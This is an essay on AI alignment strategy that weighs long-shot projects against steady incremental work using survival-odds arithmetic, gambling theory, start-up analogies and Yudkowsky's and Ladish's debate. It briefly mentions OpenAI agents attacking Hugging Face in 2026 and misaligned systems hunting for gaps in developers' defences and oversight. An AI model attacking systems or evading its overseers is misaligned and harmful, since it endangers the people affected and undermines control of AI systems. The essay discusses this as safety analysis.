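Suppose a research team can carry out one of two projects. Project A will certainly double the odds of survival. Project B has a 10% chance of multiplying the odds by 100, and otherwise does nothing. Both are much more powerful than anything a real team is likely to find, but large numbers make them easier to compare.

If the chance of survival is 1%, Project A raises it to 2.0%. If Project B works, it turns odds of 1 to 99 into 100 to 99, or a 50.3% chance. If it doesn't work, the chance stays at 1%. The overall chance with B is therefore 0.1 × 50.3% + 0.9 × 1%, or 5.9%. The same calculation for other starting points gives the following results.

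| Chance of survival before | After Project A | After Project B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 12.9% |
| 10% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| 20% | 33.3% | 27.6% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 54.9% |
| 90% | 94.7% | 91.0% |

B is better when the starting chance of survival is below about 10%, and A is better above that. B loses its advantage because no project can raise the chance of survival above 100%. From 50%, even a complete success for B adds only 49 points, and it happens one time in ten, so B adds about 5 points on average, while A adds nearly 17. When the starting chance is very low, there is much more room for B's hundredfold gain.

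A team will usually be unsure how likely a bold project is to work, and how much this matters depends on the starting chance of survival. If that chance is 1%, B needs only a 2% chance of working to match A. It needs a 10% chance if survival starts at 10%, and a 34% chance if it starts at 50%. A pessimist who overestimates a long shot's chance of working by a factor of four may therefore still be right to choose it, while someone who thinks survival is about as likely as not should want a project with a much better chance of working.

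In the simplest case, a bold project has a chance c of working and guarantees survival if it does. It raises the chance of survival, p, by c(1 − p), while doubling the odds of survival raises it by p(1 − p)/(1 + p). The bold project is therefore better only if c is greater than p/(1 + p), which is close to p when p is small. A project with a 10% chance of working beats a sure doubling of the odds only if survival is otherwise less than about 11% likely, and one with a 1% chance only if survival is otherwise less than about 1% likely.

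Most estimates of the chance of survival are far above either figure. The typical respondent in the survey of AI safety leaders, who puts survival at 75%, should take the sure doubling in a choice like this one. But real incremental projects are far weaker than A. If the best one available raises the odds by only 1%, a much less impressive long shot can beat it, even at fairly good odds of survival. The team has to compare the actual projects, because a low chance of survival favours the bold one but doesn't settle the choice.

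The size of the possible success also matters. If B multiplied the odds by 10 instead of 100, it would give a 1.8% chance of survival starting from 1%, slightly less than A's 2.0%. It would do worse than A from every other starting point too, so a long shot with a respectable but limited payoff can be worse than steady work however grim the situation is.

### When counting bits gives the wrong answer

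Project A adds one bit for certain. Project B has a one in ten chance of multiplying the odds by 100, which would add 6.64 bits, so it adds 0.66 bits on average. Someone maximising the average number of bits will therefore choose A whatever the starting odds. But if the chance of survival starts at 1%, B makes survival about three times as likely as A does.

Maximising the average gain in bits and maximising the chance of survival can favour different projects because the logistic curve bends. Below 50% the curve gets steeper as the log odds rise, so doubling a gain in bits more than doubles the gain in probability, provided the result is still below 50%. Suppose survival is 10% likely, and one project is certain to add one bit while another has an even chance of adding two bits or none. Both add one bit on average, but the certain project gives an 18.2% chance of survival and the uncertain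 one gives 20.4%. Near the top the curve flattens, and the certain project becomes the better choice. Starting from 90%, it gives 94.7% and the uncertain one gives 93.6%.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay used a lottery to illustrate the same problem. The lottery is equally likely to give a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival. Overall, survival is 0.55% likely, which is better than a flat 0.5%. But averaging the log odds of the two cases gives the equivalent of only 0.32%, so someone maximising average log odds would prefer the flat 0.5%. She might even refuse free information about which case she was in, because getting it would lower her average, whereas someone whose aim is survival would have no reason to refuse it.

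Yudkowsky answered that log odds are a short-term guide, and that the long-term aim is the probability of survival. He compared this to managing a gambling budget. A gambler who expects many more good bets shouldn't risk all her money on a 51% chance of doubling it and a 49% chance of going bankrupt, even though the bet is favourable on average. Similarly, people who expect many more chances to improve the odds, and no chance to win everything at once, should gain bits of log odds where they can.

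The two projects show when this is right. Suppose the team could carry out several projects of the same kind in a row, with gains that multiply. Starting from a 1% chance of survival, three projects like A would raise it to 7.5%, and three like B would raise it to 15.7%. With five of each, the results are nearly equal, at 24.4% for A and 25.1% for B. With seven, A is well ahead, at 56.4% against 34.0%. Over a long series, the average number of bits decides the result, because steady gains eventually bring humanity to the steep part of the curve. If there is only one chance left, the gains cannot build up in this way.

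However, if the team already knows that seven such projects will go ahead, then survival was never just 1% likely, because an honest estimate takes account of the work that other people will probably do. If someone still puts survival at 1% after considering that work, there is at most a 2% chance that her estimate will climb to 50%, since even a 2% chance of reaching 50% is enough to make survival 1% likely today. A person this pessimistic has to believe that the further bits will almost certainly not arrive, which makes B look better.

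The reason her estimate is 1% also matters. The calculation for A and B assumed that humanity is simply far down the curve. She might instead think there is a 98% chance that the problem is hopeless and a 2% chance that it is much easier, with even odds of survival, which again gives 1% overall. Neither project helps in the hopeless case, so she should choose the one that helps most when the odds of survival are 50%. Project A now raises her overall estimate to 1.33%, and Project B raises it to 1.10%. Two people with the same very low estimate can therefore have good reasons to choose different projects.

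### Bold play in an unfavourable game

Mathematicians have studied a similar problem. Shepp (2009) describes a gambler who owes money to the mafia and will be killed unless she repays it in full. She has some of the money and can try to win the rest at a casino. Coming close doesn't help her, so only her chance of reaching the full amount matters.

*Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2004) describes bold play, a strategy in which a gambler with a target always stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved in 1965 that no strategy gives a better chance of reaching the target when every bet pays even money and has less than an even chance of winning.

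An American roulette wheel has 38 pockets, 18 of them red, so a bet on red wins 47.4% of the time. A gambler who needs to turn $50 into $100 has that chance of succeeding if she stakes it all on red. If she instead bets one dollar at a time on red until she has $100 or nothing, the odds against her are (20/18)^50 to 1, or about 194 to 1, which gives her about a 0.5% chance. She loses about five cents on average for each dollar she stakes. With the single bold bet she stakes $50, while with the small bets she stakes about $940 in total, because she bets the same dollars repeatedly.

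The opposite strategy is best when the bets are favourable. Dubins (1998) shows that, in a version of the game with whole-number stakes, betting the minimum every time is optimal when every bet has at least an even chance of winning. The table compares the two strategies for roulette and for an imaginary wheel that favours the player as much as the real one favours the casino.

| Starting money | Chance of winning each bet | Reaches $100 with one-dollar bets | Reaches $100 with bold play |
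|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 47.4% | 0.5% | 47.4% |
| $10 | 47.4% | 0.005% | 8.2% |
| $50 | 52.6% | 99.5% | 52.6% |
| $10 | 52.6% | 65.1% | 12.1% |

Being far from her target isn't enough reason for a gambler to be bold. With only $10, she is more than five times as likely to succeed on the favourable wheel by being patient. She should be bold if the odds are against her, because then the longer she plays, the more she can expect to lose.

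In alignment, the counterpart of the casino's advantage would be a tendency for the situation to get worse while people do ordinary work. For example, AI capabilities might improve faster than safety methods, like a target that keeps moving away. Chen reports in *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos in the presence of inflation* that bold play is still best at unfavourable even-money bets when the target grows. A deadline can also force boldness when the bets are favourable. The gambler who has $10 and time for only 20 bets can't reach $100 one dollar at a time, however lucky she is. Someone who expects AGI very soon is in a similar position if incremental research would succeed but take decades.

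But the comparison fails at the most important point, because roulette has no equivalent of Project A. Every bet loses money on average, so the gambler can only choose the least bad one. If the casino offered her a few dollars for nothing, she should always take them. Incremental research that reliably improves the odds is more like those free dollars than like a small bet on red, and the theorem gives no reason to give it up for a long shot. The theorem supports boldness only for people who think that ordinary work is failing to keep up or is making things worse.

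*Subfair red-and-black with a limit* shows that bold play can be a mistake even in a casino, if the house limits the size of bets. Suppose the limit is $30 and a gambler with $49 wants to reach $100. Under bold play, she stakes $30. If she loses, she has $19, and three wins bring her only to $98. If she stakes $29 instead and loses, she has $20, and three wins bring her to exactly $100. When each win is unlikely enough, holding back that one dollar improves her chances. Alignment has similar limits, because a promising idea can absorb only so many people and so much money at once. It may be wise to keep enough in reserve for another attempt.

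A gambler can sometimes keep money in reserve without lowering her chance of success. Shepp notes that bold play is not the only optimal strategy. Someone with $60 who wants $100 at an ordinary roulette table could follow bold play and stake $40. She could also set $50 aside and play boldly with the other $10, trying to turn it into $50. If she loses the $10, she stakes the $50 on a single bet. Both strategies give her the same chance of reaching $100. So even when boldness is right, it doesn't have to mean risking everything on the first attempt.

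The gambler in the theorem also knows her chance of winning each bet, whereas alignment researchers don't know their chances of success. Berry, Heath and Sudderth (1974), in *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability*, found strategies that do nearly as well as possible whatever the true chance is. This could work in a casino that accepts bets of any size, because the gambler can place thousands of bets of a tiny fraction of a cent, learn whether the game favours her at almost no cost, and then decide how to play. Researchers can sometimes test a bold idea on a small scale with present systems. But if the important question is how the idea would work on a system far more capable than any that exists, these tests may not answer it.

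Finally, a gamble that might look reasonable for one desperate person can be terrible as a general policy. The gambler risks only her own money and life, but a developer who gambles on a poorly tested way of controlling a powerful system also puts everyone else at risk, and several developers may gamble at the same time. Suppose five developers each try a method with a 10% chance of keeping control, and a single loss of control is enough for a catastrophe. If the attempts are independent, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 1 in 100,000.

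### Companies that are running out of money

Start-up founders make a similar argument. Paul Graham (2015), who co-founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, calls a company "default alive" if it will become profitable before its money runs out, assuming its expenses stay constant and its revenue keeps growing as it has been. Otherwise it is "default dead". A common rule among start-ups is that default-dead companies should take big gambles and default-alive companies should avoid them.

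The favourite example is FedEx. In its early days the company couldn't pay a $24,000 fuel bill, and its founder, Frederick Smith, reportedly took its last $5,000 to Las Vegas and won $27,000 at blackjack. The story fits the argument for boldness because FedEx was about to fail anyway, and the $5,000 was nearly useless unless Smith could turn it into much more. But no strategy could have given him more than about a 21% chance of turning $5,000 into $24,000 at games that favour the casino. People tell the story because he won, and companies that lost their last money in a casino are much less likely to appear in business histories. The win also kept FedEx going for only one more week.

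Graham says that a company on a path to failure should find a way off it, but he warns that founders often choose the wrong bold move. When their product grows slowly because people like it only moderately, they hire a lot of staff to speed up growth, and the company runs out of money sooner. He thinks they should usually change the product instead, which is easier with fewer people. Airbnb's founders waited four months after raising money before hiring their first employee, and they spent that time improving their product. An alignment researcher who thinks that current work is aimed at the wrong target could similarly conclude that looking for a better one may be uncertain but doesn't have to be a desperate gamble or take a lot of money.

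Graham also explains why investors often encourage boldness. An investor with shares in many companies wants to maximise average profit. A strategy can raise that average while making each company more likely to fail, if the few that succeed become enormously valuable. A founder has only one company and above all wants it to survive. Humanity is in the founder's position because it has only one future, and an enormously good outcome in the best case doesn't make survival more likely. A funder of alignment research can still support many bold projects at once, because one success might be enough for everyone. That is a reason to want a variety of projects, but it doesn't justify any project that puts everyone's survival at risk.

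Start-ups do resemble the threshold model in that their results are close to all-or-nothing. In another essay, Graham tells founders that about half of them will get rich and the other half will get nothing, and that they can get rich just by keeping their companies alive. When his own company, Viaweb, was talking to Yahoo about a sale, he and his colleagues had to borrow a conference room there to persuade an investor not to back out of a funding round they needed to survive. Viaweb succeeded by surviving until someone bought it. This is closer to collecting bits than to betting everything on one attempt, and it worked because a better opportunity did arrive.

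The rule about default-dead companies is harder to apply to humanity. Founders can use their bank balance and monthly spending to calculate roughly when their money will run out, though Graham says that half of those he talks to haven't done so. Nobody can make a similar calculation for alignment with any confidence, so a person may treat humanity as default dead when it isn't. A failed company also does limited damage. Its customers can usually buy from someone else, the law normally protects its owners from losing more than they invested, and its founders can start another. A failing company has little to lose by gambling because it has these protections, which humanity lacks.

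## Planning around an unlikely hope

If a company will go bankrupt unless one large order arrives, its founder may be sensible to prepare for that order, because nothing he does will matter if it never comes. Some people reason the same way about alignment. They think that if their scheme can't work, we are all dead anyway, so they should act as if it will.

This kind of reasoning is sometimes sound. Suppose a traveller can still catch her ferry if her watch is right, but has already missed it if the watch is slow. She may as well run, because running takes little effort and the ferry is her only way home. If she could also catch a bus from the other side of town, running for the ferry might make her miss it, so she would have to compare her chances of catching each. Similarly, "we are dead anyway" is a good argument only if humanity cannot survive unless this particular scheme works.

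Yudkowsky is among the most pessimistic people in the field. In his April 2022 essay, he described raising the log odds of humanity's survival as helping it die with dignity. He still argued, for four reasons, that poor odds do not entitle anyone to plan around a convenient falsehood.

### Why Yudkowsky rejects the inference

Yudkowsky's main reason is that he thinks that in most of the futures where humanity survives, people kept an accurate view of a bad situation and improved what they could, rather than staking everything on a clever scheme that then worked. Eventually something turned out to be easier than their theories had predicted, and they still had the resources and good sense to use it. Yudkowsky calls such a break a "miracle", by which he means a surprise that his theory doesn't predict, not necessarily an event with almost no chance of happening.

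Many lucky breaks are possible, but a particular scheme usually needs a specific one. If there are fifty independent breaks with a 0.1% chance each, the chance that at least one occurs is about 5%, but the chance of the one the scheme needs is still 0.1%.

His next reason is that people rarely stop at one assumption. Suppose a researcher hopes to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe. She starts by assuming that companies will wait twenty years for her proof. Then she realises that someone must also express human intentions in mathematical form, so she assumes they will. Later she assumes that the proof can cover a very large system, and finally that every developer will use the method. Each time, she tells herself that if the assumption is false, everyone is dead anyway. If each assumption has a 20% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that they all hold falls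 from 20% with one assumption to 4% with two, 0.8% with three and 0.16% with four.

| Assumptions made | Chance that all are true |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 0.16% |

Suppose she turned down another plan at the start because it had only a 1% chance of success. By her third assumption, that plan had a better chance than hers, but she won't notice unless she keeps count. Yudkowsky says that if there were a good argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, it would justify making exactly one. He adds that people who reason this way usually don't keep track of how many they have made.

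The chances don't have to shrink this fast. If companies agreed to wait twenty years, that would suggest they took the danger seriously, which might make the later assumptions more likely. If each of the other three then had a 60% chance, the chance of all four being true would be 4.3%. She therefore has to estimate how likely each assumption is if the others hold, and she can't do that if she has stopped thinking of them as assumptions.

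As his rocket comparison suggests, Yudkowsky also expects promising schemes in an untested field to have almost no chance of working in practice. One reason promising schemes fail is that people pursue the ideas that look best to them, and some ideas look good only because the person has misjudged them. For example, an inventor might consider 100 schemes, of which one would work. If he is a fairly good judge, he might have a 90% chance of accepting the scheme that works and a 10% chance of accepting each of the others. On average he would accept about eleven schemes, and only about one in twelve of the schemes he accepted would work.

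In most fields, the inventor could then test the eleven and discard the failures. Yudkowsky thinks alignment is worse than most fields because the target is small, powerful systems strain methods severely, and nobody can fully test a method before relying on it. Yudkowsky has no measurements to support putting the chance of success at zero, and the inventor's favourites still have about an 8% chance. But even a good judge should expect much less from a scheme than his first impression suggests.

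Yudkowsky's last reason is that desperate schemes drain resources from more realistic work and often do harm. A commenter under his essay gave the extreme example of supplying pairs of researchers with unlimited methamphetamine and LSD, and letting one of each pair control an electrode wired to the pleasure centres of the other's brain, in the hope that they would produce more research. Yudkowsky answered that everyone would almost certainly still die even if this worked, and that meanwhile it would damage the reputations of people who were gathering resources and watching for the first good news.

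The same applies to less bizarre plans. A group might exaggerate how much hope there is in order to raise money. If a real opportunity then appeared, the group would need help to use it, but the people it had deceived would have little reason to believe the group.

### When even one assumption is too many

A person can be wrong to build her plans on an unlikely assumption even if it is the only one she makes and she estimates its chance honestly. Suppose a team's scheme depends on a premise that has a 2% chance of being true. If the scheme succeeds 30% of the time when the premise is true, its overall chance of success is 0.6%.

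The same people could instead work on general readiness, meaning skills, organisations and other resources that would be useful after many different kinds of break. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a break that nobody can foresee, and a 20% chance that readiness would then be enough for success. This gives a 1% chance of success overall, which makes readiness the better choice.

The team won't see this if it acts as if its premise is true, because it then ignores the 98% chance that the premise is false. That omission makes the scheme look much better than readiness, since the scheme has a 30% chance if the premise is true and readiness has only about 1%.

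The scheme would match readiness if its premise had a 3.3% chance of being true, and it would beat readiness if readiness could make use of only one break in ten. Yudkowsky's warning about optimism also applies to the estimate that the scheme would succeed 30% of the time when its premise is true. If the correct figure is 10%, the scheme's overall chance falls to 0.2%. The readiness figure may also be too high, but it depends less on one detailed design that the team chose because it looked good.

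A scheme that does damage needs a larger benefit to be worthwhile. Suppose other people's readiness already gives humanity a 1.0% chance of survival, and the scheme would halve this whenever its premise is false, perhaps by taking their money or making the field look foolish. The scheme adds 0.6 percentage points and subtracts 0.49, so it barely helps. If it destroyed their readiness entirely, it would lower the overall chance from 1.0% to 0.6%. Someone who thinks "we are dead anyway" will count the gain and ignore the loss, because the loss occurs only in cases she has already given up on, even though those cases contained nearly all of humanity's chance of surviving without her.

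### What readiness could consist of

Almost any work could be called general readiness, but Yudkowsky described it more specifically in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, an edited transcript of an online chat from September 2021. When an anonymous participant asked how he would reassign alignment researchers if he could, he first said he didn't know. He saw no way to succeed through hard work alone, and suggested preparing for a favorable development that nobody could yet identify.

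Among other things, he wanted a large machine learning project whose staff could trust each other and keep their results private. He had only a few ideas to test with it, and he called them stupid. But he thought people would plausibly need such a project in any future where they got lucky, so it was worth building before anyone knew how it would be used. He admitted he didn't know how to build one.

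He cared about privacy because even if someone discovered how to make alignment possible, people would need time to do the work of applying the discovery. If developers had already published most of what was needed to build AGI, their rivals could catch up within months. Even if the first three groups to build it held back, the fourth might not. A company that began guarding its results only when AGI was obviously close would be too late, because the earlier results would already be public.

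One of Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the advice more practical by recommending that people think about which lucky breaks are relatively plausible, what evidence would show that one had happened, and how to take advantage of it. He also recommended building teams in advance, and gave Redwood Research as an example of a group that could become excellent at running experiments.

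At the time of the chat, Redwood was a couple of months old. By 2026 it was one of the two organisations that OpenAI invited to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Redwood's founders couldn't have planned for that attack, but the organisation they built had skills that proved useful when it happened. This only modestly supports the case for readiness, since investigating a failure is much easier than solving alignment.

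People also disagree about which work leaves humanity better prepared. Yudkowsky thought that most alignment research at the time would be useless for superintelligent systems. A participant replied that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky suspected that they valued decades of small steps equally and disagreed mainly about how hard alignment was and how soon AGI would arrive.

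Another participant asked about making the public afraid of AI research. Yudkowsky said this might gain three months to two years, but he worried that people would then be too afraid to allow the project that could use the extra time. Officials might also decide that their own country had to build AGI first. Participants answered that public opposition had slowed human genetic modification by more than three months, and that it was far from certain that fear would block a useful project. Support for a pause in the 2026 poll of US voters suggests that worried people may favour delay, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a promising alignment project.

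A person who says she is working on readiness should be able to name several different breaks and explain how her work would help with each. If she can name only one, she is betting on a scheme.

### Playing to one's outs

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish offers another way to think about long odds. The idea came from a conversation with Eli Rose, who mentioned a habit of good players of the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing should work out which cards she could draw, or which cards her opponent could fail to draw, that would still let her win. These are her outs, and she should play so that she can take advantage if one comes up. She may be tempted to limit the damage and make small gains instead, but if she is far enough behind, she will almost always lose that way.

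Suppose a card player has 40 cards left in her deck and will lose next turn unless she draws one of three. Her chance of doing so is 7.5%. She should play as if the right card is on top of the deck, even if this means attacking with creatures she would normally keep back for defence. This "dead anyway" inference is correct here because she knows what is in her deck, a narrow loss is no better than a heavy one, and nobody suffers if her gamble fails.

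Ladish writes that the world is much more complex than Magic and that people can't just wait for a particular card. They may have to spend most of their time looking for outs, such as an alignment method that might work, exceptionally talented people who could do the research, or policies that would give researchers more time and reduce racing between developers. Some people now count making humans more intelligent as an out too.

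Ladish says that his advice differs from Yudkowsky's in mindset, not strategy. They share a goal, and both warn against assuming that an unlikely scheme will work. But "dying with dignity" makes Ladish think of a terminally ill patient who has accepted death, while "playing to your outs" makes him think of someone who knows she will probably lose and is still carefully trying to win. Which picture is better for morale may depend on the person.

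One of his readers thought the phrases also direct people's attention differently. When every plan seems to leave humanity with no chance, a person may be unable to tell which plan makes survival more likely, but she may still see that one plan is more sensible than another. The reader compared this to tidying a computer program when you don't know where the bugs are. Someone looking for an out, by contrast, is looking for a specific thing that could win.

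The two approaches may be similar in practice. Ladish wrote that he didn't know of any outs. He was working on things that an out might require, while hoping that someone would find one and occasionally trying to find one himself. Most of this is what Yudkowsky means by preparing for an unknown break.

### Objections to the card player's approach

Several readers of *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* doubted that people would follow the slogan as carefully as Ladish does. Joe Collman objected that people working on alignment, unlike Magic players, don't know their outs. What looks like an out may not be one, and the known outs may be a small share of those that exist. Someone who does everything she can for the out she has in mind may therefore ruin others that she never noticed. This can happen even if she never decided that hers was the only way to survive, because she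 may simply have forgotten to ask.

Ladish agreed that outs are very hard to find, but he didn't think Yudkowsky's approach avoided the difficulty, because people with no route to victory will probably lose. He expected that in most futures where humanity wins, somebody found an out and played to it. This is a fair reply on that point, but it doesn't address the worry about ruining unknown outs. Someone who makes general improvements is less likely to ruin them than someone who sacrifices everything else for a single plan. Collman thought the idea could be good for many people, as long as they were very clear that they don't know all the outs.

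Another reader noted that one of the player's possible outs is that the next few turns will be less devastating than she expects. In that case, nearly any desperate play is worse than ordinary good play. Suppose there is a 15% chance that her opponent's cards are weaker than she thinks, and that she would then win 60% of the time by playing normally. Normal play gives her a 9% chance of winning, which is better than the 7.5% chance of drawing the card she needs.

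Even the best available out may do too much harm to be worth taking. A reader compared a drastic action that improves humanity's chances by 2% with one that improves them by 0.02%. The larger improvement might justify a lot of suffering, but the smaller one might not, even if nobody can think of anything better. A Magic player never has to weigh this because any win is better than any loss.

Another objection came from a reader who expected that a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership would do many unrelated things, often working against each other. For example, one person might try to alarm the public about AI companies while another quietly tries to win those companies' trust. Or one might press the companies to publish their safety research while another presses them to keep it secret.

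People pursuing different unlikely plans could lower their combined chance of success even if they interfere with each other only slightly. If a hundred people each pursue a different plan with an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5%. If each person's efforts reduce everyone else's chance by one hundredth, the combined chance falls to 3.6%. Each person's choice could still be reasonable from their own point of view. Talking to each other before they act would help, but someone who is sure that only her plan can work has little reason to compromise.

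Ladish's reply mainly addressed another worry in the same comment, that his slogan encourages wishful assumptions. He had relied on Yudkowsky's warning about those, and he thought the bigger problem was that too few people were trying to come up with good plans. Collman largely agreed, but said it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so the slogan could inspire a large majority of readers to do useful work and still do harm overall because of a few others.

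Ladish agreed that this was a legitimate concern. He took some comfort in the tendency of people drawn to rash, destructive plans to be bad at carrying them out, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. That comfort is limited, since the cult still killed more than a dozen people when it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Well-meaning and competent people can also do damage if they are wrong about which plans are safe.

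### Betting, believing and working on a necessary part

A person can reasonably act on an unlikely premise without believing it. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient almost certainly has an untreatable disease, but sees a 5% chance that he has an infection that antibiotics would cure. If the drugs are cheap and safe, she should prescribe them. She should also tell his family that he will probably die, and keep treating his pain. If she convinced herself that he had an infection, she might do neither.

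An alignment researcher can spend years on a method that will help only if a premise she considers 2% likely is true, provided she has compared the method with the alternatives and counted the harm it might do. She can then work as hard as someone who is certain of the method, but she should still say 2% when a funder asks about the premise, and she should be ready to change course if the evidence turns against it. Believing the premise would not strengthen the case for her project, and it would make her worse at comparing alternatives, counting harms, reporting the odds and changing course.

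Ladish distinguishes "comfortable improbabilities", which people assume because they make the problem look easier, from things that have to work for humanity to avoid extinction. He expects any plan that could succeed to need several things to go right, and he thinks it is legitimate to choose one of them and start on it, even if the others will probably not be ready in time.

This differs from the case of the researcher with four assumptions, whose plan had a 0.16% chance, because a person who works on one of the four conditions can change its probability. If she raises it from 20% to 40%, she doubles the chance that all four hold, to 0.32%. If she only assumes it, its probability stays at 20%. One person can assume a condition that another is working to bring about. For example, a researcher who starts a twenty-year project without asking whether she will have twenty years is assuming a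 delay, while a diplomat who negotiates limits on AI development is trying to cause one.

How much this work is worth depends on how many plans need it. For a single plan with a 0.16% chance, doubling the chance adds only 0.16 percentage points. If ten separate plans like this all need the same part, the gain is about ten times as large. Working on something that every successful plan needs would be better still, and would also be a good way to prepare for an unforeseen lucky break. A reliable way to tell whether a powerful system is aligned might be needed by nearly every plan, because people would want it however they built the system.

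A specialist can easily persuade herself that her subject is necessary in this sense. She can check by asking people with quite different plans whether they would use her results. If none of them would, her work depends on a single plan, and she should judge the work by that plan's chance of success.

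## Mistaken pessimism and attempts that backfire

A p(doom) of about 90% can rest on different beliefs. Ruth thinks humanity has a 10% chance of survival however the open questions about alignment turn out. Omar thinks there is an 82% chance that alignment is very hard, which would give humanity a 1% chance of survival, and an 18% chance that it is only moderately hard, which would give humanity a 50% chance. His overall estimate is 0.82 × 1% + 0.18 × 50%, or 9.8%, almost the same as Ruth's.

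More than nine-tenths of Omar's 9.8% comes from the case where alignment is moderately hard. A project that doubled the odds of survival only in that case would add 3 percentage points to his overall estimate, while one that doubled them only in the very hard case would add 0.8. He should also care about finding out which case is real, since the answer would move his estimate to 1% or 50%. Ruth doesn't expect to learn anything that would move her estimate like that. Saying only "90%" would hide this difference between them.

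### Worlds of high and low risk

People in this debate often call each way the open questions could turn out a "world". In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates tried to work out how the risk varies across these worlds. The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker, and appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. It starts from Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which splits the risk into six steps. Building powerful AI systems that plan and act by themselves must become feasible, and people must have strong incentives to build them. Aligned systems must be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to use. Some misaligned systems must seek power over people, they must succeed so completely that humanity loses control, and that loss of control must amount to a permanent catastrophe. From his probabilities for these steps,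 Carlsmith estimated a risk of about 5% by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%.

Bates adapted the steps to cover a catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI at any date, then asked 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk for the probability of each step. A computer picked one person's answer for each step at random, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The resulting risk was below 3% in just over half of the runs, but at least 50% in about 5% of them.

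A simpler example shows why so many of the worlds were safe. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, each with a probability of either 10% or 90%, and nobody knows which. The average for each step is 50%, so the average risk is 12.5%. But in one world in eight, all three probabilities are high and the risk is 72.9%. In half of the worlds, at least two are low and the risk is below 1%. One low probability is enough to make the product small, even if the others are high.

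Bates's headline estimate of 1.6% is harder to defend. It comes from averaging the log odds across the worlds, which gives the wrong answer here, as it did for the lottery that a reader of Yudkowsky's essay described. For someone who accepts the model, the probability of catastrophe is the plain average of the same worlds, about 9.6%.

A reader pointed out that the method also mixes different people's answers as though they were unrelated. Suppose one person gives each of six steps a 10% chance and another gives each of them 99%. The first puts the risk at one in a million and the second at 94%, so someone who trusts them equally should say 47%. Mixing their answers step by step gives an average of only 2.6%, because most of the mixtures contain several low numbers. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers instead, the plain average rose from 9.6% to 17.3%. In any case, disagreement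 among 42 people is weak evidence of how the risk really varies, since they may all share a mistake.

The point about spread still holds despite these criticisms, and it also works in reverse. Suppose a pessimist thinks that survival needs three things to go right, and that each one, independently, is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance. Her average chance of survival is 12.5%. Half of her possible worlds are nearly hopeless, and almost three-quarters of her chance of survival comes from the one world in eight where all three things are likely. She is in much the same position as Omar, even if she has never thought of her estimate that way.

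A pessimist may also have overlooked some of the ways humanity could survive. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) discusses a model with four. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people could ban it, powerful systems could turn out to be aligned, or people could reliably detect and disable the ones that aren't. If each has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it fail, the chance of doom is 6.25%. Grossi points out that the last two are connected, because people would probably use AI to oversee AI. If half of the possible oversight methods need an aligned system, the chance that oversight works after alignment has failed is only 25%, and the chance of doom rises to 9.4%.

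But there may also be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. Adding one to Grossi's original calculation, again with an even chance of working, halves the risk to 3.1%, and adding four cuts it to 0.4%. Grossi concludes that nobody can sensibly put a number on this part of the estimate. Unknown ways to survive aren't a reason for general optimism, because there may be unknown ways to fail as well. But they do mean that someone who has ruled out every route to survival she can think of shouldn't jump to a 99.9% risk.

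### Assuming the worst and believing it

Some researchers may become too pessimistic because they assume the worst as a precaution and then mistake that assumption for a prediction. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes several reasons for assuming the worst. A misaligned system looking for gaps in its developers' defences will tend to find any that exist, so closing most of them achieves little. The training process doesn't search for gaps in this way, so if half the models it might produce are aligned, developers have a 50% chance of getting an aligned one, however dangerous the others would be.

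Another reason to assume the worst is that a solution for hard conditions will also work in easier ones. A cryptographer designs a code as if someone were reading every message, though she doesn't believe anyone is. An alignment researcher may similarly design a method assuming that nobody can inspect a model's internal workings. This is a sensible way to do research, but it gives the researcher no reason to raise her p(doom). Phuong of Google DeepMind suggested separating the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to work on the cases where they do.

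The essay answers the second question using the logistic success curve, which is steepest at a 50% chance of survival. Someone should therefore aim at worlds worse than she expects if her p(doom) is below 50%, and at worlds better than she expects if it is above 50%.

This advice is incomplete, because it also matters how likely each world is. If a person gives a world probability q, and the chance of survival in that world is p, then a small gain in log odds there is worth an amount proportional to

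q × p(1 − p)

An optimist might assign 80% probability to a world where survival is 97% likely and 20% to one where it is 60% likely. Her p(doom) would be about 10%. The formula gives 0.023 for the better world and 0.048 for the worse one, so she should aim at the worse one, as the essay recommends.

For a pessimist, the formula may or may not give the same answer as the essay. Suppose she expects a world where survival is 5% likely but thinks she might be in a better one where it is 50% likely. She should aim at the better world only if she gives it more than a 16% chance. If she gives it 10%, her p(doom) is above 90%, and she should still aim at the world she expects. But if survival in the expected world is only 1% likely, a 4% chance of the better world is enough to justify aiming at it.

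Aiming at a better world differs from planning around an unlikely hope because the formula includes that world's low probability. Someone who says "we are dead anyway" leaves that probability out. The formula also assumes that the work adds the same number of bits in both worlds, but a real project might add many more in one than in the other, and some work, such as training researchers, is useful in both.

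The essay attributes its advice for pessimists to Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, but the dialogue is about a different choice. Amber has invested in a company planning to build drones that buy and sell goods by themselves. She asks Coral, a computer security expert, to advise its head, Mr Topaz. He isn't worried about people tricking the drones into handing over money, so Coral puts the odds against his building a secure system at 1,000,000 to 1. A few tips might improve them to 200,000 to 1, which would raise the chance of success from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The same fivefold improvement in odds would raise a 15% chance of success to 47%.

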